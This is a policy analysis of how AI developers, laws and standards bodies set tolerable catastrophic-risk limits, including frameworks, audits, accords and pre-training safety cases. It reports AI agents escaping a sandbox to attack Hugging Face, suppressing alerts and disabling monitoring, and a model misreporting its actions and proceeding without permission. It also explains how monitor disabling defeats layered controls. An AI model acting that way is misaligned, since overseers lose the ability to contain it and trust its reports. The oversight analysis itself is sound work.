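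The benefits of AI are as hard to estimate as the risks. Caputo and colleagues point out that nobody can easily predict how much one system will contribute to curing cancer, or compare economic growth with deaths in a terrorist attack. They want assessors to consider benefits eventually, but would base tiers on harm alone until the methods improve. Maritime regulators have tried using company revenue to measure benefits, applying an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit from aviation to shipping. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, because a scientific discovery can help millions of people without earning its developer much money.

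The AI researcher Oren Etzioni tells Broad and Metz that he worries far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI system doing so. If he is right, spending money on laboratory safety might save more lives than spending it on containing AI. Applying the same limit on deaths to both risks would make that comparison possible, though it would still rely on disputed estimates.

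### Who is entitled to set the limit

AI companies largely decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. They know their systems best, but they receive much of the profit while other people bear most of the harm. The Delphi panel considered users and the public most vulnerable and assigned developers and governments most of the responsibility for prevention. Peter Slattery, another of the study's researchers, told MIT Sloan that competition gives both laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety.

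Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ideally set risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. The Oxford memo likewise assigns the decision to governments and public deliberation, but warns that companies may gain too much influence over the authorities and auditors who oversee them. It could reduce this problem to have companies supply evidence about their models, independent assessors estimate the risk, and a public body choose the limit before seeing the estimate.

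British nuclear policy offers a precedent. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk to workers and the public. HSE (1988) responded with guidance that explained its reasoning, so people outside the industry could examine and dispute it.

A national regulator has a weaker claim to set a risk limit for AI, because most of the people at risk may live in other countries. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. If it alone accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a million deaths spread evenly around the world, about 96 per cent of the expected victims would have no vote on the decision.

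## What companies, laws and standards bodies now require

The main laws and industry agreements in force in December 2026 set no maximum probability of catastrophe for an AI system. California requires the largest developers to publish how they judge severe risks, and the European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to explain this to regulators, but both let each developer choose its own thresholds. Outside scrutiny has grown since July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several developers have since promised to give independent evaluators access, and Australia's government plans binding rules. Most of these changes affect who checks a developer's work and still let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

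### How the leading developers judge risk

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all compare their models with capability thresholds, but they do not cover the same risks.

| Developer | Risks with thresholds | What the thresholds describe |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | For example, help with known weapons, help with novel weapons, and AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one |
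| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | "High" models could amplify existing routes to severe harm; "Critical" models could open unprecedented ones |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research; exploratory levels for misalignment | "Critical capability levels", at which a model poses a heightened risk of severe harm |

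OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model that reaches its High capability threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, safeguards must also be in place during development. The company is studying five other dangers for which it has set no such thresholds, including nuclear weapons, AI systems that copy themselves, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It handles persuasion outside the framework, mainly through rules on how people may use its products. A very persuasive model could cross a threshold at Google DeepMind that has no equivalent at OpenAI.

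Companies can set very different thresholds for the same danger. Anthropic defines "highly capable" models as those that could double the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. If 2024 was a typical year, a model that tripled the pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. The companies are closer on biology, where both distinguish help with known weapons from help with novel ones, though neither quantifies how much help would cross its threshold.

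Developers also word their verdicts on individual models in ways that are hard to compare. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of its upcoming model Astra that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and in September it classified the model as Critical. OpenAI's caution in August was useful because the company began taking precautions before it was sure. But an evaluator could have written the same sentence whether they put the chance that Astra was Critical at 2 per cent or 60 per cent.

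Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to describing residual risk, because they are based on a model's abilities and likely behaviour together with the safeguards around it. In February 2026 the company judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would misuse its access inside an organisation in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. That description could fit a chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical capability levels. This conclusion covers only the model's abilities, so readers cannot tell how much risk the company thinks a model just below the threshold would pose.

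A third kind of verdict compares a model with the one before it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra with users about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision prevented a regression, but it did not depend on an estimate of the risk from GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use.

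OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could change how it judges models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the rewrite to models that were approaching or crossing thresholds largely drawn up in 2023. A two-level scale can't distinguish between models that have reached the top level, so a model with twice Astra's cybersecurity abilities would still be rated Critical.

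### What outside assessors found

The most detailed scoring of company frameworks comes from SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice the company did not mention scored 0, and one it addressed in moderate detail scored 50. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed the results.

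| Framework | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The lowest overall score was 8 per cent, for the Canadian company Cohere. No company stated the most risk it would accept, its risk tolerance, as a combination of probability and severity. No company described how it had arrived at a tolerance either, for instance by consulting the public. OpenAI received 10 per cent on the criterion for quantified tolerance because it defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not give the probability of such harm that it would accept. Elon Musk's xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but did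 not state a tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers those thresholds exploratory.

The companies also set no measurable target for the safeguards on a deployed model, such as keeping the success rate of users' attempts to get round its restrictions below 1 per cent. Without such a target, nobody can show that a safeguard is strong enough for the ability that triggered it, even if the company tests both.

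According to the paper, a company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 51 per cent overall, so much better frameworks are possible with existing ideas. The true figure is probably higher. The paper gives 28 per cent as the best combined score for analysing and evaluating risks, which is the same as OpenAI's own score. But Meta scored higher than OpenAI on setting a tolerance, and several companies scored higher on security thresholds, so combining the best scores should give more than 28 per cent.

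There are also reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. They also scored only what the frameworks contain, so a careful company that publishes little could score lower than a careless one that promises a lot. xAI, for instance, released its model Grok 4 without the evaluation results that its framework had promised. It also removed specific capability thresholds from a draft of the framework, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceed the thresholds in that draft.

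The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives more weight to what companies do. The Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

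The risk assessment grade covers six things, including tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people, and testing by outsiders before release. A good grade shows that a company tests widely, but not that it can turn the results into a probability of harm. The Institute averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The Institute also campaigns, which affects some parts of the index more than others. One measure in the separate information-sharing category is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the Institute organised.

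The two assessments use different methods but agree on thresholds. The Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta similar advice. It also criticises all four companies for weakening or abandoning promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which broadly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by signing a Code of Practice and supplying a suitable framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological,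 radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each risk, a signatory must estimate the probability and severity of harm, although the estimate may be in words. It must also define measurable "systemic risk tiers" and explain how it uses them, with a safety margin for error, to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce that risk before going ahead, for example by restricting access to the model or not releasing it.

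Despite their name, the Code's tiers can be ordinary capability thresholds rather than bands of expected harm like those in the Oxford memo, because a signatory must define them by a model's capabilities but need not include estimates of risk. It may also use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Two companies could set their limits for biology at 40 and 80 per cent on the same test, and both could comply if they justified their choices to the AI Office.

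The Code requires at least one tier above the one a model has reached, so a company cannot run out of thresholds. If OpenAI used only its High and Critical levels to comply, it would need to add another for cybersecurity now that Astra is Critical. However, a company could meet the requirement by moving the limit upwards each time a model reached it.

California's SB 53 specifies less of the procedure. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they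 use internally. The law does not require an independent audit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both laws define a catastrophe but leave developers to decide which comparison point to use, how to estimate probability and how much risk is too much.

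California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may also discourage precise commitments. A developer that promised to keep successful attacks on its safeguards below 1 per cent would break its promise at 2 per cent, while one that promised "appropriate" safeguards could defend almost any result. A legislature could remove this disadvantage of being precise by requiring every developer to publish a numerical target, even if each chose its own.

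Courts may decide whether some safeguards were adequate. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's unfair competition law, and describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he considers risky.

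OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may bear on whether OpenAI behaved worse than its competitors, but it doesn't show that the risk was acceptable. A court could find that particular precautions were inadequate, but its judgment would come after the harm and would probably depend on the facts of these incidents. It would therefore be a poor substitute for a limit that developers knew in advance.

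Australia may give a public body more control over the standard. On 10 November, its government announced plans for a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies offering frontier models there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties, which include managing serious risks, allowing independent evaluation and reporting incidents rapidly. Companies would also have to respond when standards change, which could let officials tighten the rules without waiting for each developer to revise its framework. No draft law exists yet, and the government has not specified which models the rules would cover or what level of risk would breach them.

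### Agreements between companies and governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company agreed to have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

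Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no single testing method and names no common auditor. Auditors assess whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. If a company designed a filter to stop 90 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks, and it did, the auditor could report that the filter worked without having to decide whether letting through the other 10 per cent was acceptable. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against rules that the company did not write.

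The signatories also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices, so they may fill some of these gaps. The accord allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. For now, the administration seems to prefer what Trump called self-policing. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a federal task force announced on 4 October will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February 2027.

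Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want a permanent standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working together on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes SAFA as modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. The companies, however, plan to create SAFA without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

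The fullest account of SAFA's planned work is a Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. In it, 李 relays that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises. This could settle much of the common procedure that a baseline needs, such as how many attempts a tester must make and what a report must contain.

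The founders would also have to decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the rules could make it harder for competitors to enter the market. A body that represents three large companies has a reason to choose standards they can already meet. Public minutes and members from outside the industry would make such a choice easier to detect, but the companies had not settled the membership rules when the plan became public.

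In November, Canada, five other countries and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, and the companies agreed to permit some independent testing. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments. The next table shows which arrangements five of the developers have joined.

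| Developer | EU Code, safety chapter | White House accord | SAFA's planners | Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A common limit adopted by one of these groups would not cover all important developers. The governments of the United States and China have not signed the Paris call either.

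Formal international standards apply more widely but also let developers choose their own limits. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have a system for managing AI risks and to set its own criteria for which risks it will accept, so two developers with very different limits could both be certified. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a more specific proposal from OpenAI for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". Such baselines would make safeguards easier to compare even if countries never agreed on a tolerable probability of catastrophe.

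### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains what each will do:

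- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

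The evaluators can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This access could remove a major weakness of scoring published frameworks, because someone inside the company can see whether staff keep its promises. The evaluators might also measure quantities used in risk models, such as how often monitoring misses a dangerous action.

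The first assignments mainly cover misalignment and how well OpenAI detects it, so they will give little evidence about the chance of a biological attack. OpenAI also chose the evaluators and agreed the scope of their work with them. If evaluators found that monitoring missed 3 per cent of dangerous actions, they could publish the number, but they would have no agreed limit to compare it with.

An evaluator could also help set the standard. SAFA's planners have considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, although they had not yet contacted everyone on their list. Her experience would be valuable, but METR would then assess a company under rules its founder had helped write.

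Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the final report of an Australian parliamentary committee, which recommends making "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators a regulatory requirement rather than leaving it voluntary. Laboratories that train models abroad could meet the requirement through government AI safety institutes in other countries. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using compulsory incident reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. Companies would then have less reason to hide failures, and analysts might get better records for estimating how often failures happen.

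### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI also set out how a developer could make a safety case before training a frontier model. Developers have usually assessed a model after training it, by which time it may already have been able to escape or attack other systems. The commentator thezvi doubted the proposal would be enough, but thought a developer that fully carried it out would be far ahead of current practice.

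Stelling and colleagues distinguish three arguments a developer can make in an AI safety case: that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that controls would prevent harm even if it had them, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Before training, the first argument depends on a forecast of the model's abilities, which may prove too low. A developer already can't make this argument for cybersecurity if it expects its next model to be at least as capable as Astra. The third argument requires the developer to be confident about how a model will behave before that model exists.

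OpenAI relies heavily on controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to use by employees and another before release to the public. During research, the company keeps frontier models off the live internet in sandboxes (isolated computing environments), monitors them, and has its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet depend fully on alignment to prevent harm at this stage, and that the Hugging Face attack showed the danger of depending on sandboxes alone.

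Several layers of protection are much safer than one, provided they do not fail together. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in 1 per cent of training runs, and monitoring misses 5 per cent of escapes. If the failures are independent, an unnoticed escape happens in 0.05 per cent of runs, or 1 in 2,000. But suppose the model can also disable the monitoring in half of its escapes. The chance becomes

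0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.525 per cent,

or about 1 in 190, more than ten times as high. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. California's lawsuit notes that OpenAI itself reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A convincing safety case would have to show how likely such combined failures were, perhaps with evidence from the embedded evaluators.

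Someone would then have to decide whether 1 in 190, or even 1 in 2,000, was low enough to begin training. OpenAI's test is whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. Its own staff make that judgement. An internal advisory group may review it, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.
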